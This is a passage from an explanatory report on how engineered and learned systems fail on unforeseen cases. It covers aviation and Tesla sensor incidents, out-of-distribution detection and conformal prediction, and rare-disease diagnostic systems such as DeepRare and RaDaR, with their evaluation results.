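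NHTSA reported that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes with a missing or late warning, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

FSD's alleged safety defect remains unproven. In March 2026 NHTSA wrote that the evidence "raise[s] concerns" about how the system performs in glare and airborne obscurants, such as dust, but it did not conclude that the system was defective. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, and says that NHTSA typically completes one within 18 months. In this case, that would be by about September 2027.

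Tesla began to develop an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine incidents. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the improved detector or which cars had it.

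Low sun is common in driving, so Tesla's training data probably contain many examples of it. The system's suspected weakness is in recognising when the camera image has become too poor to rely on. Extra cameras may not help much, because the same dust cloud can obscure several at once. Sunlight does not dazzle radar, although radar has other weaknesses.

### Where foresight ran out

The cases can be classified by comparing what the designers had allowed for with what they had missed.

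| Case | What designers had allowed for | What they missed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | A false high angle of attack | Repeated spikes with a particular timing | Unimagined |
| ispace, 2023 | A broken altitude sensor | A real jump in altitude that looked like a fault | Imagined, with the wrong consequences |
| XL Airways 888T | One sensor that disagreed with two others | Two frozen sensors that agreed | Apparently treated as too unlikely |
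| Boeing 737 MAX | Activation of MCAS by mistake | The difficulty of responding amid other warnings | Imagined, with the wrong consequences |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Radiation as a general hazard | Probably the effect of a software update | Not yet clear |
| Tesla FSD | Cameras with a poor view | Allegedly, common conditions that the detector misses | Imagined, but the safeguard is in dispute |

The entry for XL Airways is inferred from the design. A system that accepts the readings of any two sensors that agree works only if two sensors are very unlikely to fail in the same way, so the design depended on that assumption even if nobody wrote it down.

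The classification also depends on how precisely the failure is described. Airbus foresaw "a false angle of attack" but not "two spikes 1.2 seconds apart", and almost any accident can be called unimaginable if it is described in enough detail. For an engineer, it is more useful to know how general a description they could have planned for and still prevented the accident. On the A330, "any sequence of values from one unit" would have justified the test that ATSB had in mind, without anyone having to predict mixed-up labels.

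### What carries over to learned models

Hand-written software, like a trained classifier, can fail on cases that nobody anticipated. The tests of the A330's filter covered only the faults that somebody had listed, much as a test set covers only the classes that somebody collected. The lander's change of route resembles a covariate shift, because the terrain changed while the sensor and the task stayed the same.

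Training a model on past flights would not have solved the A330's problem, because the logs would have contained no known example of the spiking fault in 2005 and only three by the end of 2008. A model trained on artificially corrupted readings might have coped with the second spike, but only if its developers had varied the timing enough. The accident doesn't show whether such a model would have been safer overall than the filter.

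Rule-based systems and neural networks have to be repaired differently. Investigators could follow the A330's rules and find the step that let a false value through, and Airbus could then remove it. A neural network usually has no single rule to correct. Its developers can add examples of glare and retrain it, but they then have to test how far the improvement extends and whether performance has worsened elsewhere.

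### Why accident reports cannot give failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as flight hours. Accident investigators start from an event that did harm, so they can easily miss harmless failures. The air-data unit on Qantas Flight 72 had produced the same kind of spikes on a flight in September 2006. The crew of that earlier flight switched off the unit's air data after 30 minutes, maintenance staff found nothing wrong with the unit, and the warnings looked like a nuisance. The event became evidence of a rare failure mode only after the accident two years later.

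Other events may have gone unrecognised. The ATSB found that airlines generally recorded which aircraft had a problem but not which individual unit was responsible, and that manufacturers usually heard about a fault only if the airline removed the unit. Records of car crashes have similar gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD in use. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting.

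Exposure can be just as hard to measure. Calculating how often FSD crashes in glare requires the distance it has driven in glare, and the number of cars on the road cannot replace that figure. ispace's first lander made only one descent, so there is no other landing data for it.

Even with a good count of hours, a single event leaves a wide range of possible rates. Extending the calculation behind the rule of three to one failure, with a 95% bound on each side, shows that the A330 and A340's one pitch-down in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6 million hours to 1 in 550 million. The higher rate would exceed the certification limit of 1 in 10 million, so the service record is consistent with the requirement but does not prove that the aircraft met it.

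An average can also hide differences between individual units. More than 8,000 air-data units of this model were in service, yet two of the three known spiking events involved the same one. If every unit had been equally susceptible, the chance of two of the three events involving the same unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that a small number of units probably had a marginal hardware weakness. An aircraft carrying one of them would have faced a much higher risk than the average of three events in 128 million hours.

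## Can a model recognise that a case is new?

A classifier cannot name a disease or fault that is missing from its training data, but it may be able to detect that none of its labels fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Open-set recognition must also classify the cases it accepts. For both tasks, most methods start from an ordinary trained classifier, compute a score for each new case and compare it with a threshold.

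### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the classifier's confidence in its top label:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A low value is supposed to indicate a new case. In the earlier pump example, the classifier gave 74% to a typical worn bearing and 98.7% to a cracked impeller, a fault absent from its training data. A threshold of 80% would therefore flag the worn bearing as new and accept the cracked impeller as familiar.

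Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the output layer. Developers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features usually vary. The score for a new case with features $z$ is

$$d^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of the usual variation. Suppose the pump classifier uses two independent features. Worn bearings average 2 on one and 1 on the other, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25. A worn bearing with features (2.5, 1) has a squared distance of $(0.5/0.5)^2 + 0 = 1$. The cracked impeller's signal is three times as strong as the average worn bearing's, so its features are (6, 3) and its squared distance is $(4/0.5)^2 + (2/0.25)^2 = 128$. It is easy to reject unless it is close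 to another class.

OpenMax, a method by Bendale and Boult that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, turns a distance into a probability. It relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For each class, developers take the training examples furthest from the class average and fit a Weibull curve to their distances. The curve gives $w$, an estimate of how likely it is that a case at distance $d$ is too far away to belong to the class:

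$$w = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are the scale and shape of the fitted curve. OpenMax then moves a share $w$ of the class's raw score to an extra "unknown" class before applying softmax. In the simplest version, only the top label loses score. The cracked impeller's raw scores were 6, 1.5 and 0. If $w$ is 0.99, they become 0.06, 1.5 and 0, and "unknown" gets 5.94, which softmax converts to a probability of 98.3%.

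Fitting the curve takes a fair number of examples. Kim and colleagues tried 20 to 400 of the most distant ones, but a hospital may have only two or three patients with a rare disease.

### From a score to an abstention

A threshold turns the score into a decision to answer or abstain. Song and colleagues set theirs so that 5% of the known training cases would be wrongly flagged as new. Developers can choose this false-alarm rate using known cases alone. To measure how many new cases the threshold catches, they also need examples of new cases, so they withhold a known class from training. The detection rate for that class may be quite different from the rate for a fault that nobody has recorded.

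A stricter threshold catches more new cases but raises more false alarms. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen new case scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen known one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

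Abstention also requires a person or another system to take over. A hospital can send a scan the model rejects to a radiologist, but ispace's first lander had no reliable fallback for its altimeter.

### Medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 datasets from three medical domains. For each domain, they trained a classifier and gave it two groups of unfamiliar images: "near" images, which resemble the training data, and "far" images, which come from a different medical setting.

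- **Tissue:** The classifier looked for dividing cells in tumour samples. The near images showed other cancers, some of them in dogs, and the far ones showed cell samples prepared with different stains.
- **Surgery:** The classifier identified instruments in gallbladder operations. The near images came from operations with other instruments, and the far ones showed bowel polyps and cataract surgery.
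- **Brain:** The classifier distinguished healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on MRI scans. The near images showed stroke lesions, large tumours and CT scans, and the far ones showed hearts and abdomens.

The table gives the AUROC of the three scores described above and of the highest-ranked method, MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network.

| Method | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
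|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| OpenMax | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Maximum softmax was close to useless for near images in all three domains. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it missed about 92% of near images on average, while Mahalanobis distance missed about 51%. For brain scans with stroke lesions, the classifier's outputs for "healthy" were nearly identical to its outputs for familiar scans.

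Far images were usually easier to recognise as new, as expected, but not in surgery, where 19 of the 24 methods did worse on far images than on near ones. Many had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the new images as more familiar than the known ones. The classifier had a class for "no instrument", and its scores for that class were higher on the polyp images than on familiar images. That label was correct for almost all the polyp images, since almost none contain an instrument, but the high scores did not indicate that the images showed a different part of the body.

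The near images from surgery included robotic instruments that the classifier often mistook for a grasper. Its average confidence in the grasper label was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images of robotic instruments.

MDSEns looks promising, but its scores should be discounted somewhat. It weights the layers using examples of both known and new images, so it had already been tuned on the kinds of novelty in the test. It also seems to respond largely to changes in equipment. It separated tumours almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but did much worse on another human cancer from the same scanner and laboratory. A patient with an unseen disease at the hospital that supplied the training data would be more like the second case.

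The same sensitivity makes MDSEns reject familiar diseases. It flagged tissue from the original type of tumour, imaged with a different scanner, with an AUROC of 0.99, higher than for the new cancers. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that hospitals may want a warning about a new scanner too, because a model trained on limited data may not work on it. But a doctor who sees the warning cannot tell whether the disease or the scanner caused it.

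Methods based on features did better than those based on probabilities on medical images but worse on everyday photographs, so results on photographs did not reliably predict which method would work on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that this is because medical images vary less and so form tighter clusters, but they leave the explanation open.

### Withheld machine faults

Detection worked far better in the bearing experiments by Song and colleagues. They trained a network on a healthy bearing and four faults, then tested it on four other faults, one at a time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Mahalanobis distance detected at least 99% of the examples of each new fault. Maximum softmax detected every example of one new fault but only 51% of another, and 79% on average.

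The researchers' own method trains the network to group examples of the same fault and separate different faults. It caught between 74% and 100% of cases, depending on the fault. The paper gives an average of 98.6%, but the four results it lists average 92.4%. On these figures, the older and simpler Mahalanobis distance performed better.

These withheld faults were not very different from the known ones, which might make the test harder. One was a damaged rolling element with a defect 14 thousandths of an inch wide, and the training data included the same damage at 7 and 21 thousandths. Other features of the set-up make the test easier. All the recordings had the same load and nearly the same speed, so a change in working conditions could not cause a false alarm. Each fault in this collection was also typically machined into a separate bearing, so a detector may partly be recognising a new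 bearing rather than a new fault.

Kim and colleagues tested a different approach for reactor coolant pumps. For each known condition, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were images made from vibration data, including the path traced by the shaft. All the autoencoders should reconstruct a new fault poorly, so a large error from every one suggests that the fault is unknown.

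On a laboratory rig, the researchers trained on normal running, unbalance and misalignment, and withheld rubbing until the final test. They report overall accuracy, counting a withheld fault as correctly classified if the method labelled it unknown. The autoencoders scored 99.0%, OpenMax 97.0% and a softmax threshold 79.9%. On simulated pumps, with three other faults withheld, the scores were 99.7%, 91.6% and 76.1% respectively.

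Overall accuracy combines missed faults and false alarms, but it still limits how many of either there can be. The rig test had 800 samples, so 99.0% accuracy means eight errors. If the four conditions were equally common, rubbing accounted for 200 samples. The detection rate would then be 96% if all eight errors were missed cases of rubbing, and the false-alarm rate would be 1.3% if they were all false alarms. Softmax scored 75.0% in every run on the data used for tuning, where oil whirl was the withheld fault. With equal classes, a method would get that score by identifying every known condition and never detecting the unknown one.

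Two of the three faults in the final simulated test combined unbalance with oil whirl, which the researchers had already used as an unknown fault when tuning the methods. They also note that neither dataset covers conditions in a working nuclear plant.

### Uncertainty, distance and novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to this family of methods. Maximum softmax measures whether a network is unsure which known label to choose. Mahalanobis distance measures whether a case's features are far from those of the training examples. Both can miss a new case if the network clearly favours one known label and the case's features resemble those of the training examples.

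One experiment tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as new to a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. To tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, a network can rely on fur or ears, which dogs also have. Training does not reward it for learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so their features overlap. No threshold can separate cases that have the same features. A skin-cancer model could place a Merkel cell tumour among the basal cell carcinomas for the same reason.

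A model can also be uncertain about a familiar case because the case is ambiguous. For example, a network can reasonably be uncertain between two labels when a photograph shows two known objects. Li and colleagues tested how well softmax and similar scores separated such photographs from images of new classes, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. In medicine, a patient with two common diseases might trigger an alert while a patient with a disease missing from the training data does not.

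Several obvious remedies turn out to have problems of their own:

- **An extra "unseen" class:** Developers can train on examples of other things and label them "unseen". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
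- **Several networks:** An ensemble can flag cases on which its members disagree. But as the amount of known data grows, the members become more certain about how to divide up the known classes and may agree on a new case too.
- **Training for uncertainty:** Developers can train a network to give low confidence on a collection of outliers. This helped with most new classes in their tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions.
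- **A larger network:** Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and new images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tested, its AUROC on a difficult set was more than 5 points short of perfect.

Modelling the known data directly doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose known readings are centred on 0 and new ones on 2, with the same spread. Under an accurate model of the known readings, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although a reading of −2 almost certainly comes from the known group. To separate the groups, a detector should give higher readings a higher novelty score. It can't learn to do this from the known data alone, because the new readings could just as well have been centred on −2.

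The objection explains why a score can fail, but not how often. In the bearing tests, the features that separated the known faults also separated the withheld ones. Li and colleagues themselves note that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because a network that has learned to distinguish more classes is more likely to have the feature that distinguishes a new one.

### What theory allows

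Could a better algorithm detect every kind of new case? In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm that sees only known cases. It succeeds if, as the number of those cases grows, its average error on a mixture of known and new cases approaches the lowest possible for its type of classifier. This must hold for every combination of known and new cases in a specified family.

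They prove that no algorithm can succeed if the family includes every possible combination. The difficulty arises when known and new cases overlap. Suppose a certain set of symptoms can come from either a known disease or a new one. The best policy is to give the known diagnosis if the new disease is very rare, and to abstain if it is common. The training data are identical in both situations because they contain no patients with the new disease, so an algorithm that is right in one will be wrong in the other.

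Fang and colleagues also prove that learning to recognise new cases is impossible in some settings where known and new cases never overlap. However many known cases an algorithm has seen, the gaps between them could contain unseen cases from a known class or cases from a new one. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their proofs that algorithms can learn to recognise new cases require restrictions, such as a limited number of possible distributions for the known data.

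Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between known and new cases is not enough to make detection possible, even with no limit on the type of classifier. But they find that it is possible if the two are always at least a fixed distance apart. Suppose a working thermometer reads between 15 °C and 25 °C, and a faulty reading is always more than 2 °C outside that range. An algorithm can accept any reading within 2 °C of one already recorded from a working thermometer and reject the rest. It will never accept a faulty reading, and its false alarms will become rarer as the records cover more of the range.

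If developers also know a limit on how widely the known cases can spread, they can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Without that limit, the algorithm has to determine from the data when it has enough examples. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results without a fixed distance if known and new cases don't overlap and the frequency of at least one group changes smoothly from place to place.

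These conditions are plausible for only some faults. A spike to 85 °C in a cool room is far from any ordinary reading. Drift starts from an error of zero, so at first there is no gap, and an early or mild case of a disease can look much like good health. The gap also has to exist in the numbers the detector uses. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats similar features, even though they look different in photographs.

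### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one label, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. To get 90% coverage, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. It sets aside 99 patients with known diagnoses and scores how badly each patient fits their own diagnosis, for example by how low a probability the model gave it.
2. For a new patient, it tries each diagnosis in turn and calculates the same score.
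3. It keeps a diagnosis if at least 10 of the 99 patients fitted their own diagnosis as badly or worse.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is among the 10 worst at most 10% of the time, so the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model will produce large sets.

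The guarantee depends on trying the true diagnosis. If the hospital tries only diagnoses it has recorded before, the set can never contain a new one. Coverage therefore cannot exceed one minus the missing mass. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a statistical model in which new labels keep appearing. After $n$ cases, the probability that the next label is new is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + n}$$

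where $\theta$ controls how often new labels appear. With $\theta = 100$ and 100 cases, the probability is 100/200, or 50%. A method that aims for 90% coverage will then achieve at most 50%. The hospital would need 900 cases before the limit rose to 90%.

Their remedy is to add a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen, which they call a "joker". The set includes the joker unless there is enough evidence that the label is not new. In its simplest form the test calculates

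$$\psi = \frac{\Phi_1 + 1}{n+1}$$

which is nearly the same as the Good-Turing estimate. For the hospital with 10,000 patients and 300 diagnoses seen once, $\psi$ is about 3%. The hospital has to decide how much of its 10% error allowance to spend on leaving out the joker wrongly. If it allows 2%, every patient's set includes the joker, and if it allows 5%, none does.

A more useful version also considers the patient's features. It scores how ordinary each person's features are and compares the patient with the 300 people whose diagnoses appear only once. With an allowance of 2%, it leaves out the joker if the patient's features are more ordinary than those of at least 101 of them. This works only if people with rare diagnoses tend to have unusual features. Li and colleagues identify this reliance as a weakness in other methods too.

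The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. If 3% of patients have a new diagnosis and the hospital tolerates a 10% error rate, a method can meet its target while missing every patient with a new diagnosis. Xie and colleagues propose choosing the allowances from the data. They acknowledge that this may invalidate the formal guarantee, but report that coverage held in their experiments.

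### How many alerts are right?

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong in most of its alerts if unseen cases are rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is unseen, and a detector catches 80% of unseen cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are right:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.6\%$$

Of 100,000 cases, 100 would be unseen, and the detector would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 known cases. A specialist would have to review about 63 alerts to find one unseen case, and 20 unseen cases would pass without an alert.

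The result depends heavily on how common unseen cases are, as the same detector shows in three settings.

| Unseen cases | Caught per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 0.016% |

The AUROC would be the same in every row because it does not depend on how common new cases are. A detector can therefore score very well on a benchmark and still produce mostly false alarms in practice.

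Catching more unseen cases would barely change this. If 1 case in 1,000 were unseen, a detector that caught all of them would be right in 2% of its alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alerts to about 14%, but the stricter standard would probably also miss more unseen cases.

Whether 63 reviews per discovery is too many depends on what each review requires and how much harm a missed case would do. A second look at a scan may be worthwhile if it occasionally finds a treatable disease. For a machine that produces a continuous signal, a 5% false-alarm rate is unworkable unless something combines the alerts. Song and colleagues divided their recordings into segments of 0.042 seconds. At that rate, a monitor that judged each segment separately, with no overlap, would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day on a healthy bearing.

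A second check can remove many false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it also catches 80% of unseen cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the original 100,000 cases, both checks would flag 64 unseen ones and about 250 known ones, so about 20% of the joint alerts would be for unseen cases. Two scores from the same network are unlikely to have such independent errors. If the network computes the same features for a cat and a dog, every score calculated from those features will also be the same. A laboratory test or a second type of sensor is more likely to catch what the network missed.

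## How do diagnostic systems handle diseases with few or no recorded patients?

A detector that flags a patient as unfamiliar still leaves the doctor without a diagnosis. But most rare diseases have a published description, even if no hospital has seen enough patients to train a classifier. Several diagnostic systems therefore use these descriptions to fill gaps in the recorded cases.

### Ranking diseases by their symptoms

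A program can compare a patient with a disease description more easily if both use the same vocabulary. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) gives each abnormality a standard name and code, so low muscle tone is "hypotonia", HP:0001252, whether the doctor wrote "floppy" or "poor tone". Specific terms are grouped under more general ones. The HPO's curators also list which abnormalities occur in which diseases and, where the literature allows, how often. The July 2024 release covered 8,297 diseases, according to *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*.

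LIRICAL, a program that ranks genetic diseases, uses these frequencies to calculate a likelihood ratio for each symptom $x$ and each disease $D$:

$$LR(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid D)}{\Pr(x \mid \text{not } D)}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the disease, and one below 1 counts against it. Multiplying the ratios gives the combined weight of the symptoms. Suppose a child has low muscle tone, a hole between the heart's upper chambers and repeated infections, and a doctor is considering two invented diseases, A and B.

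| Symptom | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | Background frequency | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low muscle tone | 90% | 60% | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| Hole in the heart | 40% | 5% | 4% | 10 | 1.25 |
| Repeated infections | 20% | 80% | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| All three | | | | 60 | 20 |

Disease A comes first, mainly because of the heart defect. The calculation needs no training example of either disease.

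A ratio of 60 still leaves disease A unlikely. If about 8,000 diseases start out equally likely, the odds of A rise from 1 in 8,000 to 60 in 8,000, a probability of about 0.7%. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the diseases start out equally likely. If B were ten times as common as A, B would come first. ClintLR, an extension of LIRICAL, adds a doctor's intuition about the likely kind of disease to the calculation.

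Genetic data can narrow the list much further. *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* describes a child for whom LIRICAL combined seven symptom terms with gene sequencing and ranked the gene *ARID1B* first, with a probability of 96%. Three of the seven terms were feeding difficulties, aspiration (food or fluid entering the airway) and infections due to aspiration. One underlying problem could cause all three, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would count some of the evidence more than once.

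The recorded frequencies can be very rough. If the literature describes three patients with a disease and two had a certain symptom, its recorded frequency is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. If the symptom's background frequency is 10%, the true ratio of its frequency in the disease to its background frequency could be from about 1 to 10. However, *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* reports that improving the HPO's coverage of this group of diseases made matching patients to them more accurate.

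### How DeepRare searches for evidence

The HPO's entries can lag behind new publications, and someone has to code each patient's symptoms before LIRICAL can rank anything. DeepRare automates the coding and also searches the literature. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe it as a language model that directs more than 40 specialised tools. It handles a case in five steps:

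1. It converts the doctor's notes into HPO terms.
2. It searches the web for relevant papers and a database for similar patients, and runs older symptom-matching programs.
3. If the patient's genes have been sequenced, it ranks the variants by how likely they are to explain the illness.
4. The language model drafts a list of candidate diseases from all this material.
5. It looks up each candidate and checks it against the patient. If none holds up, it goes back and searches further.

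DeepRare produces a ranked list of diseases with references. Without retraining, it could find a disease described last month, as long as its searches find the paper.

Most of DeepRare's accuracy seems to depend on this process rather than on the choice of language model. On five public datasets, GPT-4o alone ranked the correct disease first in 26% of cases, while DeepRare with GPT-4o as its central model did so in 55%. With DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding figures were 27% and 57%.

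The main evaluation used 6,401 cases from eight datasets, seven public and one from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. A ninth dataset, from a children's hospital in Hunan, brought the total to 6,563. The number of diseases is 3,134 in the preprint but 2,919 in the abstract of the *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026).

DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases across the public datasets when given HPO terms. The 15 comparators included symptom-matching programs, general and medical language models, and other systems that combine several models or search the web. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, averaged 33.4%. The language models tested are now well out of date, so DeepRare's lead over a current one could be smaller.

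The average also combines datasets of very different difficulty. DeepRare scored 78% on 40 cases taken from research papers but only 29% on 1,875 from MIMIC-IV, the hospital records also used in MIMIC-RD. Published cases are often typical and well documented, and a system that searches the web might also find the paper a test case came from. The hospital results are therefore a better guide to ordinary use.

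Adding gene sequences raised DeepRare's share of correct first choices from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital. Exomiser, an established program that combines symptoms and genes, scored 55.9%. DeepRare's lead was smaller at the Hunan hospital, where it scored 63.6% to Exomiser's 58.0%, a difference of about nine of 162 patients. Exomiser is one of the tools DeepRare uses, so this comparison measures what the rest of the system adds.

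### DeepRare against five physicians

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. They began with 200 Xinhua cases and removed 37 that the physicians considered too poorly documented. The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools.

| | Right disease first | Right disease in the top five |
|---|---|---|
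| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Physicians (average) | 54.6% | 65.6% |

DeepRare and the physicians had the same information, HPO terms alone, but doctors normally read the full notes, question the patient and order tests. The physicians could also list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, which may have lowered their top-five score. The experiment didn't test whether doctors make better diagnoses when they use DeepRare. The short BMJ commentary *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes the system's design favourably but calls its clinical impact unproven.

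Ten specialists separately checked the references that DeepRare gave in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of them accurate, meaning reliable and relevant to DeepRare's diagnosis. Such checks help detect invented sources, and the specialists found some web addresses that led nowhere. But a reference can count as accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, because a real paper can correctly describe a disease the patient doesn't have.

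Three specialists also reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 41% of them, DeepRare had given the wrong weight to a symptom, for example by emphasising a common antibody over a much more informative enzyme result. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that closely resembles the right one. More reading might not help in this second group, because a genetic test may be the only way to distinguish two diseases with the same symptoms.

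### Turning descriptions into patients

Developers can also write synthetic training cases from a description of a disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, did this for RaDaR, a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They trained it on 49,170 real cases from published reports and 104,666 synthetic ones.

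Each synthetic patient starts as a list of symptoms that Orphanet associates with a disease. The software chooses up to three common ones as the main complaints and adds others at random, favouring frequent ones. It then makes the list less tidy by replacing a few symptoms with vaguer terms, adding some from similar diseases and sometimes leaving out part of a long list.

The researchers made 30 symptom lists per disease. GPT-4o turned each list into a case history without the disease's name, which made it less likely to copy the textbook description. The researchers then supplied the name, and GPT-4o corrected anything implausible. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out the reasoning from each case to its diagnosis, and RaDaR learned to imitate that reasoning.

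The real cases covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 1,000,000. Adding the synthetic cases raised this to 32.84%, leaving about two-thirds with no training cases. The training set covered 5,877 rare diseases in total, and nearly 2,000 others were absent because the databases did not list their symptoms.

The researchers trained several versions of a smaller model to measure the effect of the synthetic patients. For diseases with no real training cases, adding synthetic ones raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points. A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08% overall, compared with 37.58% for one trained only on real cases.

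This result is encouraging, but a synthetic patient adds little information beyond what was already in the disease's description or in the language model that wrote the case. Suppose Orphanet's entry is based on two patients who both happened to be short. Most of the 30 synthetic patients would probably be short too, even if most future patients were not.

The model trained only on synthetic cases did better than the untrained one even on diseases for which the researchers couldn't make synthetic cases, so some of the improvement wasn't tied to particular diseases. The model had presumably learned something general about how to work through a case.

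Accuracy kept rising as the number of synthetic cases per disease increased from 1 to 30. In the fitted curve, accuracy is proportional to $n^{0.082}$, where $n$ is the number of cases per disease. Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies accuracy by $2^{0.082} \approx 1.06$, which would raise a model from 40% to about 42%. On hospital records the exponent was 0.056 (confidence interval 0.013 to 0.100), so the benefit there is less certain. Chen and colleagues suggest that generating more cases would help, but the benefit could level off once the cases cover everything in the descriptions.

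### RaDaR on hospital records

The full RaDaR model listed the right disease in its top five for 66.9% of 211 patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters, did so for 61.8%. At three other hospitals, RaDaR's rate ranged from 48.1% to 84.1%.

The researchers then gave RaDaR the records of 113 patients who had made several visits before anyone suspected the right disease. They had it list up to ten candidate diagnoses for each visit, using only the records available at that point. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the eventual diagnosis at a visit before the one where doctors first documented suspecting it. The average lead was 1.87 months.

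These patients had waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms, including 40 before they reached the hospital in the study. A lead of 1.87 months is about 4% of the total. Chen and colleagues point out that the model might save more time if doctors used it earlier, but their study had no records from those years. Everyone in the group turned out to have a rare disease, so the study can't show how often RaDaR would lead to unnecessary tests for patients without one.

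### The physician trial

The strongest evidence for RaDaR comes from a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Each physician first diagnosed five written cases unaided. Then 40 physicians tried the same cases again with an internet search, and the other 36 used an internet search plus RaDaR.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
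| Accuracy unaided | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Accuracy with assistance | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

Physicians' accuracy was 21.44 percentage points higher with RaDaR than without it (95% confidence interval 11.20 to 31.68). A typical physician got about 2.5 of the five cases right with RaDaR, compared with 1.4 without it.

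Physicians made fewer mistakes with RaDaR but, more worryingly, were much more likely to feel sure of the mistakes they did make. The 76 physicians' answers work out to 39 confident mistakes in 200 cases without RaDaR and 60 in 180 with it, a rise from about 20% of all cases to 33%.

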